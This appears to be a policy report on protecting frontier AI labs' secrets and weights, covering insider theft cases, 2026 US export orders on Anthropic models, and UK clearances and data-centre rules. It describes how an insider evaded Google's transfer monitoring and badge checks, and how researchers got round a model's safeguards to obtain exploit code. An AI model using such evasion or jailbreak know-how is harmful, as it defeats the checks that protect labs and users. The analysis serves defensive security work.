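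According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He started on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The conversion got the files past a Google system that monitored certain data transfers, according to the announcement of the charges, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Uploading to Google's own cloud service may have made the traffic look ordinary.

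Prosecutors first accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 500 files. They raised the figure to more than 1,000 in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and at the trial presented evidence of more than 2,000 stolen pages. The files covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on chips bought from other companies, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. None of the reported secrets was a model's weights. The files were closer to algorithmic secrets, although they were more about building and running a cluster than training a model.

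The plain text of 2,000 pages is roughly six megabytes. Even with an outbound cap of 25 kilobits per second, sending it would have taken only about half an hour.

Google's buildings already had guards, cameras at most entrances, badge readers, extra restrictions on some floors and escorts for visitors. The company also required two-step login and recognised devices, and limited access to the secrets Ding stole to staff whose work related to them. Ding passed these checks because he was one of those staff.

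Ding's badge records also gave a false location. Google compared badge records with the locations of network logins to spot employees who seemed to be in two places at once. On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 another employee scanned Ding's badge at his office while he was in China, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said he had got an intern to do this so that he would appear to be at work. A guard who compared faces with badges would probably have noticed, but the scans only hid Ding's absence, and he had taken most of the files long before.

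### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the hundreds of files in the first account. Later that month, according to the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer. He resigned on 26 December, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

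According to The Wire China, Google's security staff then received a tip that Ding had been presenting himself in Beijing as the head of a new company. On about 29 December they locked his laptop, searched its activity logs and found the earlier uploads. They also saw the borrowed badge in the entrance footage. Just over 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google had kept the evidence but apparently did not examine it closely until it received a tip from outside its monitoring system.

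In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and overturned them in August, but the trade-secret convictions stood, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison.

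In his August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. If the August description is fair, it is worrying for the labs, because a more careful thief might have kept going for longer than 19 months.

The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and on 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four others connected to it. China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). So far, the courts have established that an insider stole secrets, but not that he did so for a state.

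### Would a cleared office have stopped him?

Ding used a laptop that could open confidential files and also reach a private cloud account, so better locks would not have stopped him. FSC rules would have kept SECRET files off such a laptop, but they do not cover commercial secrets like the ones he took. Google could have blocked the uploads itself without holding a clearance.

The personnel rules would have had a better chance. Ding spent almost five months in China, from October 2022 to March 2023, and joined investor meetings for a company that had offered to make him chief technology officer. Google told its staff to report remote work from abroad and restricted network access from China, but Ding never told it about either of his Chinese companies. A manager who followed the IPSA standards on foreign travel and suspicious behaviour might have asked the right questions, but Ding was willing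 to mislead an investigator and might also have lied to a manager.

An engineer with similar permissions at Google DeepMind's King's Cross office in London could also copy similar files. Google's guards and cameras in the US would not affect this, and the quality of those in Britain would make little difference.

### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*.

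Accounts differ on what the hacker learned. According to Jackson (2024), *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, the intruder took details of how OpenAI's technologies were designed. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, no training data, algorithms or results are believed to have been exposed. Both could be true if staff discussed designs in general terms without posting code or data. Even so, a casual remark that some approach had failed could save a rival months of work.

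OpenAI does not appear to have explained publicly how the hacker got in or how the company noticed. Executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because no information about customers or partners had been stolen. They did not tell the police either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, was among the employees who worried about the company's security and the implications for national security.

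A cleared office would not have kept out someone who came in over a network. A London researcher's ideas can also leak through an account belonging to someone in another country, because an internal forum holds posts from many offices. The closed network in the draft SL5 standard would have offered more protection.

### Source code at xAI, and a London engineer

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has accused several former employees of taking its secrets. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who lived in Mountain View, California, accusing him of trade secret theft, breach of contract and fraud (xAI, 2025). Within days Judge Rita Lin ordered him to hand over his personal devices and temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, according to Courthouse News.

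In September xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that it had hired staff to obtain xAI's source code and data centre plans. The complaint focused on Li, another engineer called Jimmy Fraiture, and a senior finance executive whom xAI did not name. Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without letting xAI amend its complaint. She held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports.

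In her February ruling the judge wrote that Li and Fraiture had "transferred xAI's source code onto their personal devices", but saw no sign that OpenAI had told them to (Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*). At that stage of an American lawsuit, a judge assumes that the accuser's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so her statement about the two men is not a finding of fact. No court appears to have tested the evidence against either man at trial.

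Only Fraiture's case has an apparent British connection. eWeek's *xAI Sues OpenAI, Alleging Massive Trade Secret Theft Scheme and Poaching* describes him as based in London. *UK Litigation Roundup* (Liberty, 2025) also lists legal action by xAI against a staff engineer among that week's London cases. Its summary does not name the engineer, but the date, 12 September 2025, fits the same dispute. It is unclear whether Fraiture worked in an office or at home.

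If he worked in an office, strict office rules might have helped, because copying code to a personal device is much harder in a room where personal devices are banned and the computers are fixed to the desks. But the rules would have had to cover commercial code and keep the work laptop in the room. The company could have prevented the copying more directly by blocking file transfers from its laptops to devices it did not own.

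The finance executive's case shows that people outside research teams also hold valuable secrets. If a lab had only its research floor accredited, the data centre plans held by its finance department would be outside the accredited area.

### Insiders in defence work

Defence companies have tighter security than most technology firms, so thefts from them give a rough idea of what insiders can do despite strong security. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer. The secrets he stole included technology for detecting missile launches and for helping American fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. According to the US Department of Justice, he pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received 46 months in prison. That is nearly four times Ding's sentence.

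Peter Williams was more senior. He had been general manager of an American defence contractor, and US authorities say he sold a Russian broker several zero-day exploits, which attack software through flaws unknown to its maker. The exploits were reportedly meant only for the American government and some of its allies (National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*). His employer presumably guarded them more carefully than an ordinary company guards its code, but such a company relies on its general manager to help enforce the rules.

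These two cases show that accrediting a workplace does not guarantee that the people inside it won't steal or leak material. They are not evidence that clearances do not work, because thefts prevented by vetting and inspections leave no court record to compare with the failures.

### No confirmed theft of closed weights

As of October 2026, no theft of closed weights from Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI appears to have been publicly confirmed. Weights from other companies have leaked after those companies gave copies to outsiders. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA models with approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model from Mistral, a French developer, appeared on the internet. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Securing the developers' own offices would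 not have prevented either leak.

Both leaks became known quickly because the people responsible published the files. The lack of any similar leak from the three labs is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen their best weights and posted them. It is much weaker evidence against theft by a state or company that would run the model secretly, because copying the weights leaves the originals on the cluster and the lab might never notice.

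A lab that noticed a theft might not tell anyone. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion from the public for more than a year, and it came out only because people talked to a newspaper. To take an invented example, if there had been three thefts of weights, each with an independent one in four chance of becoming public, the chance that none had become public would be about 42%. The absence of publicly known thefts is therefore compatible with a few secret ones.

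### Counting the cases by access path

The table covers the four cases in which someone took information that an AI company had not given to outsiders. It leaves out the finance executive, about whom little is public, and the defence cases, which are included only for comparison with insider theft.

| Case | What was taken | Access path | Would a cleared office have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
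| Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Designs for chips and cluster software | Person and device: work laptop to a private cloud account | Probably not |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Details from staff discussions | Network: intrusion into an online forum | No |
| Li, xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Source code | Person and device: copies on personal devices | Probably not |
| Fraiture, xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Source code | Person and device: copies on personal devices | Only if the rules covered commercial code and the work laptop stayed in the room |

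Three cases involved insiders and their devices, one involved a network, and none involved physical entry to a data centre. Two of the insider cases come from lawsuits by the same employer, so they are hardly independent.

Four cases are too few to estimate how common each route is. If a quarter of all thefts involved entering a data centre, four cases picked at random would still include none about 32% of the time. These four were not picked at random. A company can sue a former employee but can rarely sue a foreign hacker, so insiders make up a larger share of court records than of all thefts. None of the four involved a contractor or supplier, although thieves have used that route elsewhere, as at the sign-in company Okta.

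All four cases also concerned code, designs or discussions, which are spread across laptops and staff forums. A thief who wanted weights would have more reason to attack a cluster. The cases therefore give labs some reason to worry about their own staff when protecting algorithmic secrets, but they are poor evidence that data centres are safe.

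## How the United States controlled access in 2026

The American government can order a company to cut off a London researcher's access to an American cluster, even if nothing has been stolen. In June 2026 it gave Anthropic an order that covered the company's own foreign staff. In September it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI, which tests models for the British government, until American officials had reviewed them.

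### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cyber security. Researchers at Amazon then got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said weaker models could do the same. The administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

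On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

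The wording covered people as well as places. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to their home country, which is called a "deemed export". According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a foreign person here means anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A company must be registered in Britain to hold a Facility Security Clearance (FSC), so it would normally be a foreign person itself.

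The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Washington time and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept access to an earlier version called Mythos Preview, but the EU's cyber security agency lost its access. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). AISI was still evaluating the models when the order cut it off, according to The Next Web (2026).

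### How access came back

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. In the first, on 26 June, he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), while foreign governments and companies were still waiting for access.

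The 26 June letter did not mention Fable 5. For four days, a British employee of Anthropic could therefore use the version with fewer safeguards without a licence, but still needed one for Fable 5, the version the company had sold to the public. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, Lutnick ended it for both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and US government researchers had tested the filter. The company also promised US officials earlier access to its most capable models, prompt reports of serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for government research. The published terms did not cover where its staff worked or how it secured its offices.

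Anthropic also kept consulting the government after the order ended. On 30 June it said it was still working with officials to extend Mythos 5 to more of its partners, including those abroad.

### The effect on research staff

Anthropic and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, both say that the order applied to the company's foreign employees. Less is known about what happened to them. NDTV, citing the New York Times, reported that nearly a week later many workers still had little idea why the government had acted. A rumour spread that Andrej Karpathy, one of Anthropic's best-known researchers, could not use the company's models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, the ban did not apply to him because he is a permanent resident with a green card.

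No published account appears to describe the London office during those weeks. Anthropic has not said how many of the staff there were American, whether it closed its foreign employees' accounts, or whether American staff kept using the models internally after customers lost them. The most likely effect is that the majority of the London staff could not lawfully use Mythos 5 for two weeks or Fable 5 for 18 days. They could still have written code and run experiments on older models.

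The table applies the wording of the letters to six people, assuming that the Commerce Department was right to treat remote use as an export.

| Person | Licence needed on 12 June? | Licence needed for Mythos 5 after 26 June? |
|---|---|---|
| British Anthropic employee in a cleared London office | Yes | No |
| British Anthropic employee at home in London | Yes | No |
| British Anthropic employee in San Francisco, without a green card | Yes | No |
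| American Anthropic employee in London | Yes, because London is abroad | Unclear, because Lutnick exempted only "foreign national employees" |
| Anthropic employee in San Francisco with a green card | No | No |
| AISI tester in London | Yes | Yes, as far as is known |

All three rows are the same. If Anthropic's London office had held an FSC on 12 June, the order would have applied to the British researchers inside it just as it applied to their colleagues at home or in California. This conclusion covers only two models and 18 days. A clearance could still help against spies, whose attempts to get in have nothing to do with export licences.

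### Whether remote use is an export

The Commerce Department may not have had the legal power to issue the order. Companies had relied on three of its opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never settle the question.

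Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that export controls fit hosted AI models badly. The controls assume that something crosses a border, but Anthropic's customers abroad send questions to a model that stays on a server, usually an American one.

The legal doubt matters less for researchers with access to the weights than for customers. Harvard Law Review points out that giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing technology. Even if a court ruled that answering a customer's questions was not an export, the US government could probably still demand a licence before a British engineer in London read the weight files. Officials therefore have the strongest legal basis for controlling the few London staff whose access matters most to the security of the weights. The same reasoning would apply to a lab sending a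 copy of the weights to a British cluster.

### The dispute over British testing

Under voluntary agreements with the labs, AISI tests new models before their release. In September its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, the next version of Anthropic's restricted model. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express. De Zoete also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

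Reports of a wider restriction appeared on 25 September. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, and that a British official had confirmed this to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, relaying Politico, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official gave the reason as "because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

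Unlike the June letter, this was apparently only a request, and the reports mention no licence or penalty. Anthropic seems to have complied, but it gave AISI no explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1, so it may have had its own reasons. The labs had seen in June what could happen if they refused. OpenAI had also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that month to a short list of government-approved partners.

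On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the American government had dropped its September request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list the others. Reports of the request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so AISI's testing of a Google model does not prove that it had received Mythos 5.1.

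He also declined to promise that the access would last. According to NDTV Profit, he told Bloomberg that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on another country's technology. Neither government appears to have published any terms. As of mid-October 2026, AISI's access seemed to rest on an understanding which the White House could withdraw as quickly as it had granted it.

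### Google DeepMind's agreement with Britain

Google DeepMind's London headquarters and its written agreement of December 2025 to give AISI priority access to its models may not protect it from such decisions. The agreement is a memorandum between DSIT and Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, signed it for Google LLC, and DeepMind's British subsidiary is not a party.

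The memorandum is voluntary, lasts 36 months and has no legal force. If the Commerce Department sent Google a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, AISI could not use the memorandum to insist on access. DeepMind's London researchers would be in a similar position, because they train and run their models on Google's infrastructure. The memorandum does not cover the security of their offices.

Google has more bargaining power than Anthropic had in June. DeepMind has far more staff in London than Anthropic, so an order that shut out foreign employees would disrupt the development of Gemini far more than a similar order disrupted Anthropic. American officials would presumably hear about the disruption quickly, and might exempt Google's employees from the start. They would then be doing so because Google depends on those employees, whether or not their office was accredited.

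### Could a clearance have earned an exemption?

Lutnick made exceptions in June on security grounds. He wrote that he had weighed the risk of diversion, meaning that the models might reach the wrong users, and was satisfied with the safeguards. According to Semafor, American officials had worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. The foreign-influence check for an FSC covers much the same risk. A cleared London office would have had an official assessment to show, and Britain could have shared it privately with the United States.

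Since September 2024, the US State Department has let approved British companies receive many military technologies without individual licences, under the AUKUS defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. This is a precedent for writing trusted British firms into American export rules, but the Commerce Department, which wrote to Anthropic, runs a separate set of rules.

On 26 June 2026 Lutnick exempted all of Anthropic's foreign employees together. As far as the published extracts show, he did not distinguish between employees with and without government vetting, or ask where they worked. An uncleared employee in a rented London office regained access to Mythos 5 on the same day as everyone else. A clearance could have helped her only if it had led Lutnick to exempt her earlier, during the first two weeks.

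The American defence officials who know British clearances best may have had no say in the order's wording. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

AISI's case is harder to reconcile with the counter-argument. AISI belongs to the British government, which grants the clearances, and it had been testing Anthropic's safeguards with the company's consent. It still lost access in June, and the September request singled it out. The official who defended that request did not allege any weakness in British security. According to the Telegraph, AISI regained access after Narayan lobbied for it. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for making the conversations possible.

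AISI is an imperfect comparison for a lab's office, because outside testers may look for a model's most dangerous abilities, while most of a lab's own staff use it for ordinary work. American officials might therefore trust a cleared lab office more readily than a foreign government's testers. But there are no reports that an American official asked about a British site clearance, or that a lab offered one, in either dispute. A cleared company has to keep its status confidential, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that clearance played no part. The published exemptions depended on who employed a person or whether an organisation was on an American list, and a lab could have met both conditions without an FSC.

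## What accreditation could reach if clusters were in Britain

British inspectors have no authority over the American clusters that hold most of the labs' weights. If a lab put a cluster in Britain, inspectors could at least enter the building. How much that would achieve depends on the size of the sites and which British rules apply to them.

### What Britain has built, paused and lost

Britain's most powerful computer is Isambard-AI, in Bristol. It has 5,400 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, and probably draws about five megawatts. The government's Sovereign AI Fund gives British start-ups time on it. One of them, Cosine, is using it to train a large model for customers in finance, critical infrastructure and national security. There is no public sign that Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI keeps weights there.

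Stargate UK, which OpenAI announced with Nvidia and Nscale in September 2025, was meant to be larger. OpenAI's commitment was loose from the start. It said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore offtake" of (consider renting) up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and that the number could grow to 31,000. The chips were to be spread over several sites, including Cobalt Park in north-east England. OpenAI wanted them for work where the computer's jurisdiction matters.

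OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, just after the period when the first chips were due. A spokesperson said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) took "regulation" to mean Britain's unsettled rules on training AI with copyrighted material. But Stargate UK was meant to run finished models, so the cost of energy was probably the more serious obstacle.

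Nscale's flagship British site is in Loughton, Essex. Microsoft, its only announced customer, pulled out in October 2026 because the grid connection expected in 2027 had slipped to the early 2030s (TechRadar's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). The delay does not concern Nscale's campus in West Virginia, where Anthropic is renting. Ministers had promoted Loughton as the country's largest sovereign AI data centre, but in March the Guardian found that it was still a scaffolding yard (Mint's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale’s UK AI data centre project*). Nscale says it remains committed to the site and is looking for other sources of power.

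Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, Hertfordshire, in September 2025 to help meet demand for its cloud, search and AI services. Google does not appear to have published how many AI chips the site holds. In the same month the Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a contract, reportedly worth £400 million, for an air-gapped cloud. Google offers Gemini models on such systems, so the ministry may already hold a copy of some Gemini weights, but neither Google nor the ministry appears to have confirmed this.

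Other companies have announced smaller sites or have yet to give details. Nebius, a cloud company, plans three British installations that should reach a total of 65 megawatts in 2027. BT and Nscale plan AI data centres at three BT sites. The American company CoreWeave is building in the government's AI Growth Zones, five areas where data centres get faster grid connections and cheaper electricity.

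### Training a frontier model or only running one

A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws 120 kilowatts, and cooling adds a quarter, so each chip needs just over two kilowatts. The table uses this rough conversion between chips and megawatts to compare the British projects with the first building at Monarch, the campus in West Virginia. The last column shows how long each site would take to do what the Monarch building could do in three months, if all the chips were equally fast.

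| Site | Chips | Power | State in late 2026 | Time to match three months at Monarch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | About 5 MW | Running | More than 10 years |
| Stargate UK, first phase | 8,000 | About 17 MW | Paused | 7 years |
| Loughton | 23,040 | About 48 MW | No announced customer; grid power expected in the early 2030s | 2 years 5 months |
| Stargate UK, full size | 31,000 | About 65 MW | Paused | 1 year 9 months |
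| Nebius, three installations | Not published | 65 MW | Due to reach full size in 2027 | 1 year 9 months |
| Google, Waltham Cross | Not published | Not published | Open | Unknown |
| Monarch, first building | About 220,000 | 460 MW | Due to start in late 2027 | 3 months |

The chip count for Loughton comes from Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026). Radar Digital is a minor outlet, but the count equals exactly 320 racks of 72 chips, which suggests a real design. The comparison makes the British sites look stronger than they are, because Monarch will have newer and faster chips, and both Stargate UK and the Nebius plan divide their chips between sites, which makes training one model across all of them much harder.

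Bengio and colleagues say frontier training takes tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, and both Loughton and the full Stargate UK would have been at the bottom of that range. Either could have trained a strong model with all its chips in one place, but a lab with a cluster like Monarch could have trained several better ones in the same time.

Isambard-AI could train a model comparable to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, according to outside estimates. Each of Isambard's chips can do about 10¹⁵ a second, of which perhaps a third would be useful, so the whole machine would need about four months. A leading model of late 2026 would probably need far more computation than Isambard could supply.

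Any of these sites could run a frontier model. One rack can hold a complete copy, so even the first phase of Stargate UK could have held more than 100 copies. On present plans, Britain is therefore much more likely to host inference copies of the labs' best models than the clusters that train them.

### Which rules apply to a British data centre

An FSC would protect weights more directly at a data centre than at an office, because the inspector would examine the building that holds them. The lab would still need a classified contract and a sponsor, as it would for a London office. The clearance might cover only one locked hall, leaving most of the lab's chips outside it. If the lab rented the hall, the data-centre operator would presumably need the clearance.

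Data centres have also been part of Britain's critical national infrastructure since September 2024 (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*), a status that requires no contract. The government said at the time that a team of officials would watch for threats to the sector and that operators would get priority help from the security agencies in an emergency. The status makes it easier for operators to get advice and support, but does not itself require anyone to guard model weights.

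In October 2026 the government gained a new kind of influence through a voluntary scheme, set out in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). Data centres that pass five tests, and that ministers judge "strategic", can get help to connect to the grid faster. The security test covers secure computing for public services, sharing information with the National Cyber Security Centre, and cyber standards above the usual minimum, according to The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). In November the government still had not decided what "strategic" means.

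The scheme could help protect model weights because developers badly want grid connections. The government has little to offer a commercial lab in return for securing its London office, but it could offer faster grid connections on condition that developers limit outbound data or allow inspections of the data hall where the weights are held. There is no sign that it plans to do so.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it could do for a lab's commercial weights |
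|---|---|---|
| FSC | A classified contract | Protect them only if they share the cleared area or the government classifies them |
| Critical national infrastructure | Being a data centre | Bring advice and emergency help |
| Data Centre Covenant | The operator's choice to seek faster power | Raise the site's cyber security, by an amount not yet fixed |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, if it becomes law | The data centre's size | Require general cyber security and reports of serious attacks |

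### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

This Bill would update the 2018 rules that cover the computer systems behind energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. It would extend them to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and critical suppliers, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Operators would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face bigger fines for breaking the rules.

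The Bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The Commons sent it to the Lords in June, peers added a clause on AI, and MPs have since debated that clause. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the government would pass the Bill. The government also plans another amendment, which would commit it to reviewing whether the rules should cover government services (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

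As first published in November 2025, the Bill applied to data centres with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, or ten megawatts if a company ran the site only for itself. Neither threshold depends on what the machines store. A rack with a full copy of a frontier model draws about an eighth of a megawatt, so a lab could keep a copy in a small private server room that the rules did not cover.

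The rules also have a different purpose from the labs' own security. A government speaker told the Lords in July that they exist to "keep lights on" and taps running, and that their scope is deliberately narrow (Westminster Brief). Copying a model's weights does not interrupt any service. If the operator noticed the break-in, it might have to report it, depending on the final wording and how the regulator interpreted it. Good cyber security would still make the theft harder.

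The AI clause grew out of plans ministers announced on 12 October. The government said it would explore using the Bill against risks such as AI systems that escape human control, and would look at how companies report serious incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It tabled an amendment a week later. Further regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

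Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. If a British data centre used an AI model, she says, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause is too weak. He describes a power to gather information after someone loses control of an AI agent, and says reporting a near miss would remain voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would catch, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's company, HelmGuard, monitors its own AI agents, and he wants all businesses to know what theirs do.

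If Smith is right about the clause, an American developer whose model managed the cooling of a data centre in Essex might fall under the Bill as a supplier, even if the model's weights were in Texas. But a lab that only rented chips in the same data centre would be a customer, and its weights might get no protection beyond the operator's general duties.

Another set of government amendments could help guard against tampered equipment, which no office clearance can address. They would create special rules for high-risk suppliers and let ministers require companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office before signing them (Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*). If these powers covered data centres, officials could keep a suspect supplier's hardware out of a building that held weights.

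### A lab's model in a cleared data centre

Suppose a British department wants an American lab's best model to search SECRET intelligence reports. The lab agrees to put a copy in a British data centre where one hall has an FSC and approved IT. Someone brings the weights from the United States on an encrypted drive, probably under an American export licence, and vetted staff load them onto a single rack. The department's analysts reach the model over a government network, and the rack is not connected to the lab.

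| What might need protecting | Does the British clearance protect it? |
|---|---|
| The copy in the cleared hall | Yes, against intruders and unvetted staff |
| The analysts' questions and the model's answers | Yes, while they stay on approved systems |
| A version tuned on the SECRET reports | Yes, while it stays in the hall |
| The lab's master copy in the United States | No |
| Copies that serve other customers, including any elsewhere in Britain | No |
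| The training methods, which staff in London and San Francisco know | No |
| The next version of the model | No, until the lab delivers it |

The department gets most of what it wants, because its main concern is its own data. The lab gets much less, because although its model is now very secure in one hall in Britain, a spy can look for the weights in any other building that holds them.

A clearance would not show that the model was safe to use either. If someone had corrupted it during training so that it gave misleading answers to certain questions, the lab would deliver the fault along with the weights. The department would have to test the model or ask AISI to test it.

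### Why each copy adds a place to steal from

Suppose a lab keeps the same model in ten data centres, each with a one per cent chance of losing the weights to a thief in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them in a year is about 9.6%. Adding the cleared British hall, with a risk of half a per cent, raises that chance to 10.0%. The weights are then slightly less safe than before, even though the new site is the safest of the 11.

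If the British hall instead *replaces* one of the ten sites, the chance of a theft falls to about 9.1%. A lab that moved its British customers from an ordinary data centre to a cleared one, and deleted the old copy, would therefore improve its security a little.

These figures are invented, and real thieves would not choose sites at random. A capable spy would look for the weakest site, so a well-guarded new one might add almost no risk as long as weaker ones existed. A British copy would matter most to a lab that had followed the draft SL5 standard and confined its best weights to one building, because it would give that lab a second building to guard and a second set of people a spy could bribe.

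A lab might also reduce the harm from theft by sending Britain a smaller or older model. A thief would have less reason to steal it, but it would also be less useful to the department.

### Moving the main cluster to Britain

A lab could go further and train its best model in Britain. A British authority could then, in principle, assess a London researcher's whole access path, including her office, her vetting, the link to the cluster and the cluster itself. Material passing between her and the cluster would not need approval to go overseas. Accrediting the London office would protect the weights most under this arrangement.

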